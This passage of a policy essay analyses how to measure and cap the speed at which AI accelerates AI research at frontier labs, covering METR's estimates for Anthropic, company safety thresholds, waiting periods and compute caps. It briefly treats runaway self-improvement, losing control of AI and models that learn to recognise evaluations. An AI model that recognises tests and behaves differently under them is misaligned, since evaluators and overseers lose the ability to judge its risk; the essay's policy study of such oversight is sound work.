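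1. Training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, labour uplift has to be the square of that, or about 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up ideas faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the pace. After several months, it may need to be about 10.

If labour and compute are equally important, a labour uplift of 10 makes algorithms improve about 3.2 times as fast as they would without AI. Applying Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training runs gives a multiplier of about 2.4, which is higher than the observed acceleration.

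Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls in October, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considers the polls very loose evidence, since staff voted with emoji reactions.

Even so, the polls allow a rough test of the two conversions that Greenblatt and Anthropic use. The table shows the multiplier each conversion gives for several labour uplifts.

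| Labour uplift | Multiplier by Greenblatt's conversion | Multiplier by Anthropic's conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5, Kwa's estimate from code in July | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 12, the October polls | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 17 | 3.0 or more | 1.7 |

If the multiplier is about 1.7, staff overstated their uplift more than threefold under Greenblatt's conversion and slightly understated it under Anthropic's. Understating it would be unusual, because people often overestimate how much AI helps them. The right conversion may lie between the two. The multiplier may also be well above 1.7, as Cotra's argument suggests, and Greenblatt's conversion would then require a smaller correction to the polls.

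Kwa's multiplier is lower than METR's under either conversion. Part of the difference may reflect a real increase over time, because Kwa used code from the first half of the year and METR was judging October. But Kwa's method also measures only how much coding agents help with writing code, and by autumn they were doing much more than that.

### Whether extra compute counts as AI's effect

METR's confidence about training compute does not necessarily apply to experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that once AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips, because each additional chip is more useful when more ideas are ready to test.

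Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula for algorithmic progress. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by K, and the company responds by multiplying experiment compute by K as well:

speedup = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, AI's effect on labour supplies 55% of the speedup and the extra chips supply 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR credits to AI in the same proportions gives 44% to AI's effect on labour and 36% to compute, with 20% unexplained. In a doubling of progress, AI's effect on labour would contribute a factor of 1.36, extra compute 1.28 and everything else 1.15.

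Some of METR's interviews fit this account. One researcher said that only ideas and compute now held them back, and no longer code.

The main weakness is the assumption that extra chips always cost the same. Their cost may rise, because a company has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. In that case, a laboratory whose labour uplift was 4 would do best to increase its experiment compute by only half, instead of fourfold. Tadepalli doubts that the adjustment was so small, because leading laboratories reconsider how to divide their chips all the time.

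A different exponent could also make METR's figure plausible. If labour counted for 90% of research and compute for 10%, extra chips would account for little. But companies spend less on research staff than on research compute, and if they divide their money sensibly, labour's exponent is probably below 0.55. A lower exponent would reduce AI's share further.

Tadepalli's argument shows what a sensible company would have done, but we still need evidence that Anthropic did it. Experiment compute was already growing during the earlier period and helping to sustain the old pace, so only growth beyond that trend can explain an acceleration. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI found that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes chips that serve customers, so it could have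 grown fourfold a year even if compute for research grew no faster than before.

Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing its experiment compute for each quarter since early 2024. It took a step towards this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies report how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. Estimating the multiplier would require figures for the earlier period as well as the present.

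Even complete records would not settle which progress counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had made them more useful, someone could reasonably count the resulting progress as an effect of AI, and Tadepalli suspects that METR did. The answer depends on whether the regulator compares actual progress with a case that removes only the AI or one that also removes the chips bought because of it.

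| Imagined change | What happens to the extra chips | AI's share of the doubling | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic loses its AI tools tomorrow | It keeps them | 44% | 1.4 |
| Anthropic never had AI tools | It never bought them | 80% | 1.7 |

With a ceiling of 1.5, Anthropic would comply in the first case and exceed the limit in the second. The multiplier holds other inputs equal, as in the first case, and the lower figure is correct if Tadepalli is right about compute. The first case is also easier to audit, because an auditor can count a company's chips but would have to guess why the company bought each one.

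Under the narrower definition, a company at its ceiling could keep accelerating by adding chips, and safety researchers and lawmakers would lose just as much time as if AI had caused all of the acceleration. Tadepalli concludes that rules should restrict research compute. A regulator that does not want to do that would do better to limit the observed acceleration, which includes the extra progress however much of it auditors attribute to AI.

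### Tests that are too easy

All of these calculations depend on tests that can still distinguish better models from worse ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had become less confident that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, because models were reaching the top of the company's most concrete tests.

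This makes a slope less reliable because of how the index's formula converts test scores into ability. On a test of 100 equally difficult tasks, a model gains 0.04 units of ability by going from 50 correct answers to 51, but 0.70 units, about 18 times as much, by going from 98 to 99. Near the top of the test, one lucky answer or badly written question can change a model's estimated ability by as much as several months of progress would. If a model gets everything right, the test gives only a lower limit on its ability.

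Harder tests of AI models take longer to build. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take a human programmer. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, twice as long as the leading model had managed two months earlier. Measuring human times directly means paying skilled people to complete the tasks, so each time the horizon doubles, new tasks become about twice as expensive to time.

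New tests also measure old models poorly. Models from 2024 would fail almost every task that is hard enough for the models of late 2026, so one test cannot measure both. The regulator would need a series of overlapping tests, each of which some older and some newer models can partly solve, and the errors from linking the tests would add up as the baseline gets older. It could use fewer tests by choosing a more recent baseline, but a company that had already doubled its pace by then would appear to be on trend.

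## Choosing the ceiling and judging whether it has been crossed

A regulator who can measure the speed of research, even roughly, still needs a ceiling to compare it with and a rule for estimates that fall close to that ceiling. The leading AI companies have already set speeds at which their policies call for more safeguards or, in OpenAI's case, a halt, but no company has promised to stay below a given speed.

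### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has a threshold for automated AI research that the company can reach in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or progress could undergo a "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

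1. Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which its models' overall capabilities improve.
2. The new rate is double the fastest pace it has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. It is also double the pace it would expect without such help.
3. The automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
4. If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

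Doubling the pace here means making two years of progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, at double the pace it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

The second condition requires the new rate to be double the fastest earlier pace or the pace without AI, whichever is higher. Laboratory E, from the discussion of baselines, gains 24 index points a year, would gain 15 without AI, and gained 12 in 2022. If 12 was its fastest earlier pace, it has doubled that pace, but it is still below the threshold because doubling the 15 points it would gain without AI would take 30 points a year.

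Anthropic has rewritten this test twice in 2026. The February version tested whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress. Doubling productivity would produce much less than double the progress under either Anthropic's conversion or Greenblatt's.

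In July, Anthropic said that steady or slowing progress does not cross the threshold, however much slower it would be without AI. The company reasons that the threshold is meant to catch the onset of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace may well stay steady. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Crossing the threshold does not commit Anthropic to slowing down. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that under the previous policy, the company would stop training at a certain level of capability unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped this in February, partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors continued. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. These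 include ambitious security research, logging all critical development work so that AI can search the logs for threats, and systematically testing its models' alignment. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

It does promise to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with less careful rivals, when speed would be most tempting.

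OpenAI set a much higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. AI self-improvement becomes "critical" if a model causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives no numerical threshold.

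| Company | Speed that counts | Compared with | What the company would then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times | Its fastest sustained pace without significant AI help, and the pace it would expect without AI | Pursue its security, monitoring and alignment goals, with outside review; delay development only in the two situations above |
| OpenAI | 5 times, for several months | 2024 | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
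| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Tighten security and review the case for safety before wide use |

A company moving four times as fast as in 2024 would make four years' worth of 2024-pace progress in one year without reaching OpenAI's speed threshold. OpenAI's response is the strictest of the three, but it comes so late that the company could already have lost most of the time that a ceiling is meant to protect.

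### Two proposals for government

IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, proposes that the government decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. The government would step in only if a company exceeded a threshold. It would then give the company incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer.

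The main attraction of a threshold is political. People disagree about pacing partly because they disagree about how much automation will speed up research. A sceptic who expects no great speedup gives up little by accepting a threshold, because they think no company will ever reach it. But Fist and Khan do not propose a number. They recommend that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation first write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. They also ask how much time policymakers would have to choose a response if capabilities keep growing exponentially. If agencies begin their analysis only when research is already speeding up, companies may pass any sensible threshold before the analysis is finished.

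The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft before Congress, would go further by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would help with measurement. Hashim and colleagues noted that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If progress ran at twice the old pace, companies would make three years' worth of ordinary progress in that time. The draft has one Republican backer, so Congress may not pass it in anything close to its present form.

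### Where to set the number

Most of the proposed thresholds rest on judgement. Davidson chose a threefold speedup of software progress as the danger point, partly because he thought it would require AI that could automate more than 75% of research tasks. He chose a twofold speedup as a warning that the danger point was near.

A regulator could instead derive the ceiling from the slowest safeguard it considers essential. Suppose the trend is 12 index points a year, evaluators need three months to test a model properly, and the regulator wants them to finish before capability rises another 6 points. Capability can then rise by at most 24 points a year, which is twice the trend, so the ceiling is 2. If better tools cut testing to two months, the ceiling can rise to 3. If models learn to recognise tests, and testing takes four months as a result, the ceiling should fall to 1.5.

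This is an argument for a ceiling that moves with safety capacity. Such a ceiling would reward companies for improving safeguards, and it fits Davidson's idea of a speed limit based on the laboratory's current practices. The advantage of a fixed ceiling is that nobody can argue for raising it by citing better safeguards. If the ceiling could move, companies would always have some new safety technique to point to, and a regulator under pressure from them would find it easier to raise the ceiling than to lower it. The best compromise is probably a fixed ceiling that only the regulator can change, on evidence it publishes, with the old ceiling staying in force while a change is debated.

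**The multiplier or observed acceleration.** A limit on observed acceleration covers progress from extra chips as well as from AI, and the regulator can act without first proving the cause. Davidson recommends that a laboratory pause at least temporarily when it sees the pace of progress double, while it works out whether AI is responsible and whether the pace will fall again. He thinks many of the same protections may be needed even if AI is not responsible.

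The multiplier is more useful as a warning. Under Anthropic's July wording, a company could come to depend on AI for two-thirds of its progress without getting closer to the threshold, as long as its overall pace stayed level. If ideas then stopped getting harder to find, its pace could rise quickly. A regulator should therefore ask for the multiplier even if the ceiling applies to observed acceleration.

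Davidson's warning threshold is three years' worth of progress in 18 months, or twice the ordinary pace, with measurements every two months. He chose a long averaging window so that a lucky run of discoveries would be less likely to trigger the warning, but a long window also delays the warning when the acceleration is real. If a laboratory suddenly went from the ordinary pace to three times that pace, its 18-month average would take nine months to reach the threshold.

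| Window | Time before the average reaches 2 | Ordinary progress made in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 9 months' worth |
| 12 months | 6 months | 18 months' worth |
| 18 months | 9 months | 27 months' worth |

Short windows cause false alarms. If a laboratory makes a year's progress in one jump, it appears to be going twice as fast as usual when measured over six months, but on trend when measured over twelve. Davidson would accept one year's progress in six months as a trigger if AI was very likely the cause, because luck would then be an unlikely explanation. A regulator could adopt both tests, using the longer one for any doubling and the shorter one for a doubling already attributed to AI in the company's own records.

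Each company needs its own ceiling. METR's estimate is 1.9 for Anthropic but 1.4 for all developers together, and if a ceiling of 2 applied only to the field as a whole, Anthropic could go much faster than 2 as long as others were slower. A company far behind the leaders should be exempt until its models come close to the best. It can go three times as fast as before just by copying what the leaders have already done, without reaching a level of capability that is new to the world.

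All companies near the frontier should face the same ceiling. One of Fist and Khan's criteria for near-term policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, and a voluntary limit would do that.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, have the final say on whether the company has assessed its risks adequately and what to do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, promptly receive the decision. Their approval is needed only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose the same risks anyway. The trust can also demand an outside review. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

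A chief executive who finds that the company is over the ceiling has to slow its most valuable work because of an estimate that a reasonable person could dispute. Outside assessors don't have this conflict of interest, but they need the company's data, and a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Legal powers of that kind would make assessors less dependent on the company. Fist and Khan worry that officials might misuse a regulatory apparatus, which is a reason to have technical assessors estimate the speed and a different body decide on the response.

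### An estimate of 1.9 and a ceiling of 2

Suppose a regulator sets the ceiling on observed acceleration at 2, and the assessors report METR's figures for Anthropic, an estimate of 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company would look compliant, but it could easily be over the limit.

The chance that the company's true speed is above 2 depends on what the interval means. It is about 40% if the true speed is equally likely to be above or below 1.9 and the uncertainty on each side follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This figure is approximate because the interval leaves out uncertainty about how to analyse the scores.

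The regulator could restrict the company when the upper bound passes 2, when the central estimate does, or only when the lower bound does. Only the first rule leads to a restriction here. If the bounds stay in the same proportion to the central estimate as it rises, the three rules are equivalent to setting three different ceilings on the central estimate.

| The regulator restricts the company when | Decision at 1.9 | Estimate at which restrictions begin | Chance that the decision at 1.9 is wrong |
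|---|---|---|---|
| The upper bound passes 2 | Restrict | 1.36 | 60% |
| The central estimate passes 2 | Do not restrict | 2 | 40% |
| The lower bound passes 2 | Do not restrict | 2.53 | 40% |

Using the central estimate gives the fewest errors, but one kind of error may do more harm than the other. Suppose the ceiling is 2, reviews take place every six months, and a company judged to be over the ceiling has to slow to 1.5 until the next review. If its true speed was 1.9, it wrongly loses 2.4 months' worth of ordinary progress (0.4 × 6), and patients wait longer for any treatments that better AI might help find. If the regulator does nothing and the true speed is 2.8, the company makes 4.8 months' worth of progress more than the ceiling allowed. If the true speed is 2.1, the excess is only 0.6 months.

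A narrow breach of the ceiling does little harm, so the case for caution rests partly on the chance of a large one. It also rests on the fact that a company can train a postponed model a year later, but evaluators cannot recover the months they needed before a dangerous model existed. If each advance in AI speeds up the next, a company that does nothing about a breach for six months will also be moving faster than it was at the start.

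Each rule implies a view about these costs. A regulator minimises expected harm by acting when

chance of a breach × cost of missing it > chance of compliance × cost of a false alarm

If there is a 40% chance that the ceiling has been breached, a regulator should act if missing a breach is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting whenever the interval's upper bound passes 2 means acting on a 2.5% chance, which makes sense only if a missed breach is about 39 times as bad as a false alarm (97.5 ÷ 2.5). Waiting until the lower bound passes 2 makes sense only if a false alarm is about 39 times as bad as a missed breach. Few people would defend either ratio if it were stated explicitly. A regulator who thinks a missed breach is four times as bad as a false alarm should act once the chance passes 20%. With this interval, that happens at an estimate of about 1.7, so the regulator would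 restrict the company at 1.9.

The choice of bound also affects how hard companies work to measure their speed. If the regulator uses the upper bound, companies benefit from better data. A company whose records brought the upper bound down to 1.2 times the central estimate could reach an estimate of 1.67 before facing restrictions, instead of 1.36. If the regulator uses the lower bound, companies benefit from keeping poor records or redacting good ones. With a lower bound at only 0.6 times the estimate, the regulator would not act until the estimate reached 3.3.

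Anthropic once placed a similar burden of proof on itself. From October 2024, its policy required an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from a threshold. The present policy treats the threshold for automated research as reached when Anthropic determines that it has been, so doubt no longer counts against the company.

A regulator can match its response to the strength of the evidence. When the upper bound passes 2, it could require an outside assessment and more frequent measurements, which do little harm if the alarm is false. It could impose the restriction only when the chance of a breach is high enough to justify it. The regulator should set both thresholds in advance, because a company already at 1.9 will argue for the rule that favors it.

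### Anthropic's models in July

Anthropic faced this problem with an even closer figure. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave the company's public view that AI was making its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was fairly confident that other causes had produced the acceleration in 2025, but it thought AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

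The unredacted version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR, which read that version, calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator (a measure that should change before benchmark scores do) implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

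METR concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, but Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then. METR and Anthropic therefore seem to have held similar beliefs about the speed. They disagreed about what to tell the public when the best estimate is 1.5% below the threshold and the uncertainty is many times larger than that. METR has the better argument, because a reader of the public report could not have known that the company was that close to the threshold.

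METR also agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger.

On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment of progress up to October that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had reported Anthropic's judgment that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes.

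Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when the models were being built. By the time they confirm a doubling, it has been under way for months. In its filings, Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

But expectations are also harder to check. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't name any future models or give a date or size for the acceleration it expects. The company also redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic acted promptly or could have made the same determination in July, when its estimate was already just below 2 and its models were still improving.

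A binding ceiling that counts expected speed would need companies' forecasts on record. The regulator could require each company to file a quarterly forecast of its models' scores for the next year, and compare it with the results. A company whose forecasts were repeatedly too low would have to use a higher estimate, so that it could not stay under the ceiling by underestimating its progress.

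## Keeping research below the ceiling

A regulator who finds a company with a multiplier of 2.4 when the ceiling is 2 can't order the company to lower it. The multiplier depends on how good the company's AI tools are, how much its researchers use them and how many chips its agents run on, and the multiplier's denominator is only an estimate. The rule therefore has to restrict something the company controls. By November 2026 the debate had settled on two such restrictions. A waiting period limits which models a company may use for research, and a compute cap limits how much computing power it may use for capabilities research.

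A waiting period lowers both the observed acceleration of research and the multiplier by which AI speeds it up. A compute cap lowers observed acceleration, but it lowers the multiplier only to the extent that AI agents get fewer chips. Suppose AI makes a laboratory's research three times as fast, and a compute cap then halves the speed of all its research. The laboratory would progress half as fast, but the cap would also halve the speed it would have without AI, so the multiplier would stay at about 3. A compute cap therefore suits a ceiling on observed acceleration.

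### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law on frontier AI. Three of its five principles concern oversight: risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The other two concern pace, and one of them is a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years on mundane parts of AI development, such as writing code to filter data. A ban on using AI to build AI would forbid that work too.

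Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the period much longer.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

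In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a far longer lag, under which only AI trained at least nine months earlier could do AI research or help with it.

The effect of a wait depends on how quickly the multiplier is growing. Suppose Laboratory G has a multiplier of 4, and better models have been raising it by 10% a month. If its researchers may use only models that are at least two months old, they go back to the tools that gave a multiplier of 4 ÷ 1.1², or about 3.3. In general:

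multiplier with the wait = multiplier without it ÷ (1 + monthly growth)^(months of waiting)

| Waiting period | Laboratory G's multiplier |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 14 days | 3.8 |
| 2 months | 3.3 |
| 3 months | 3.0 |
| 9 months | 1.7 |

A regulator would need a wait of just over seven months to bring Laboratory G down to a ceiling of 2. The wait Amodei proposes would leave the laboratory at 3 or above.

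The drop is also temporary. Two months after a two-month wait begins, Laboratory G may use the models it had when the wait began, and its multiplier is back at 4. It would have reached 4.8 without the rule, so the wait still helps, but the laboratory will eventually pass any ceiling unless the regulator keeps lengthening the wait. The formula assumes that the multiplier depends only on the models. If researchers find better ways to use the old ones, the drop will be smaller.

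The effect of a delay depends heavily on which models have to wait. Under Amodei's wording, a laboratory that improves its model slightly every week might never have one with "significantly greater" capabilities than last week's. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each checkpoint, a saved copy of a model at some point in its training, with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. The wait begins on the day the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights. The company may use the checkpoint only for safety testing during the wait, which would last 10 days at first and possibly 90 later.

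In this version, the company may keep training the checkpoint during the wait. annawang considered stopping training as well, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing and that better algorithms would accumulate unused during the pause. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that is already causing harm.

### Compute caps

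On 17 November, Larsen and Dean published their proposal for a compute cap. Companies would first disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then move much of that computing power out of capabilities research. Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an imaginary company.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
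| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other use | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the cap, so the company goes from 66% to 20%. Larsen and Dean estimated the delay for a stricter cap of 15%.

Cutting capabilities research from 66% of chips to 15% would leave it with 23% of its former chips. By Greenblatt's formula, in which experiment compute has an exponent of 0.45, algorithmic progress would fall to about half its previous speed (0.23^0.45 is 0.51). Progress would slow further if AI agents were doing much of the research, because the chips that run them count towards the same 15%.

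A cap on the share of computing power used for research allows more research computing as a company buys more chips. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. If its stock of chips grew as fast, 15% of the stock after 13 months would equal 66% of the stock at the start. To hold research computing constant, the regulator would have to lower the cap from 15% to less than 4% within a year.

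*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. A single cut followed by normal growth would therefore delay progress without slowing it permanently. The model assumes that better algorithms require ever more computing power for experiments, which rules out a runaway driven by software alone. If such a runaway is possible, a company's progress could still accelerate under a fixed cap.

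Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements to main training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computing power each one required. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the requirement doubled every year, which suggests that a cap would hold back more of them over time. Barnett nevertheless doubts that compute caps are enough by themselves. A cap has the least effect on ideas that need little computing power, since a company can test a great many of them with 15% of its chips.

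Another objection is that safety research could take its chips from customers instead of from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips among these three uses. If progress at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%. This is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. If the chance at full speed is 25%, moving chips from customers lowers it to 14%.

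This result depends on the limits Gan sets for the regulator. The regulator must keep customers' losses within a budget and let every capability arrive by a deadline, so it can't choose a long delay. Within those limits, slowing research adds little. But a regulator facing a 51% chance of catastrophe would probably want to reconsider the deadlines.

### How much delay the models predict

The AI Futures Project has used its own forecasting model to estimate the delay from each lever. Lifland reports median delays to full automation of AI research and to automation of nearly all white-collar work.

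| Rule | Assumption | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Anthropic's wait stays in force throughout the climb | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Estimates for two other rules use different end points. Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and Lifland's median estimate is that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. All of these estimates are uncertain, and they come from the same small group, so their agreement is no evidence that the model is right.

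The mathematician Häggström (2026) did a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control and delays each one by 14 days, the delays add up to 84 days. Lifland's estimates for the same rule are two and four weeks.

The main reason for the difference is what happens during the wait. Häggström assumes, as a concession to Amodei, that research makes no progress in those 14 days. In reality researchers carry on with the previous model, and the company loses only the extra speed that the new one would have given:

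time lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speedup from the new model)

If each model makes research 20% faster than the last, a 14-day wait delays research by 2.3 days, and six such waits delay it by 14 days in total. That is close to Lifland's estimate for automated research, although his model is more complicated. If each model doubled the speed of research, the same six waits would delay it by 42 days. Delays to later milestones are longer because more waits come before them, and because later models may bring bigger speedups.

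The six-week postponement does so little for the same reason. It delays one training run while the research continues, and researchers can apply whatever they discover in those weeks to the run when it starts. The postponement did have other benefits. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

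A compute cap causes a much longer delay because it slows research every day, even when there is no new model to wait for. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year is also close to the 13 months a company would need to regain its former research compute if its number of chips quadrupled every year.

Häggström thinks all of this is far too little. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the car needs to stop. But Lifland calls the 14-day wait non-negligible and thinks it is useful practice for a longer one, and he considers 60 to 90 days a good first step. He would still prefer companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

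The numbers support the critics on the size of the delay. Even by Lifland's more generous figures, a 90-day wait gives safety researchers less than half a year, and Amodei thinks they could use an extra year or two. A 14-day experiment is easier to defend as a test of whether a company can keep its best model out of its own research for that long. Nobody yet knows the answer, and a regulator should find out before asking for nine months.

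### Early and late in the climb

The two levers also differ in when they have the most effect. The next table compares a laboratory where AI has only begun to help with one where it is transforming research. Each figure is the speed of algorithmic research just after the rule takes effect, relative to the same laboratory with no AI and no cap.

| Rule | Early: multiplier of 1.3, growing 3% a month | Late: multiplier of 4, growing 15% a month |
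|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 2-month wait | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 9-month wait | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 15% compute cap, down from 66% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Cap and 2-month wait together | 0.6 | 1.5 |

In the early case, a two-month wait slows research by only 6%, because older models are nearly as useful as new ones at that stage. The cap slows it by almost half. In the late case, the same two-month wait slows research by a quarter, and a nine-month wait slows it more than the cap does.

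Even if the rules don't change, a waiting period gets stricter as models improve faster, while a compute cap gets looser as the company adds chips. The cap's later effect could still be larger than the table shows, because by then AI agents do most of the research, and they need chips too. If their labour fell in proportion to their chips, the laboratory would slow to about 0.9 instead of 2.1.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) takes a similar view of the timing. The cap slows research immediately, and the lag helps more in the long term. It rates caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. Because the margin is small, it recommends pushing for whichever is more feasible. It also describes a stricter variant called a freeze, which is in effect a lag with no end. A company could never use models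 above a chosen level of capability for AI research, so better models could not raise the multiplier at all.

People in the field disagree about which measure to start with. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger has argued for blocking internal use of new models over moving computing power. Amodei wants the government to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security, and Lifland thinks he underrates compute caps. For a regulator acting in early 2027, with Anthropic's multiplier probably between 1.4 and 2.4, a compute cap would do more at first. Adding a short wait at the same time would add little burden, and the regulator could lengthen it later.

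### Telling capabilities research from safety research

Both levers require someone to decide what counts as capabilities research, but much AI research makes models both safer and more capable. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably does both.

Larsen and Dean count any research that improves capabilities toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder for a company to relabel capabilities work as safety research, but it also means that some valuable safety research has to compete for chips with the next big training run. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give. Their test is whether a company could use its supposedly harmless research compute to make models much more capable.

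Their procedure has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with its owner, the type of chip, the hours used, and the code and data involved.
2. It converts different chips into a common unit, and people and AI together sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
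4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The descriptions of randomly chosen projects are a good idea because outside researchers could read them and object that a project was really about capabilities. Larger projects are more likely to be chosen, so a company could not easily hide a major one.

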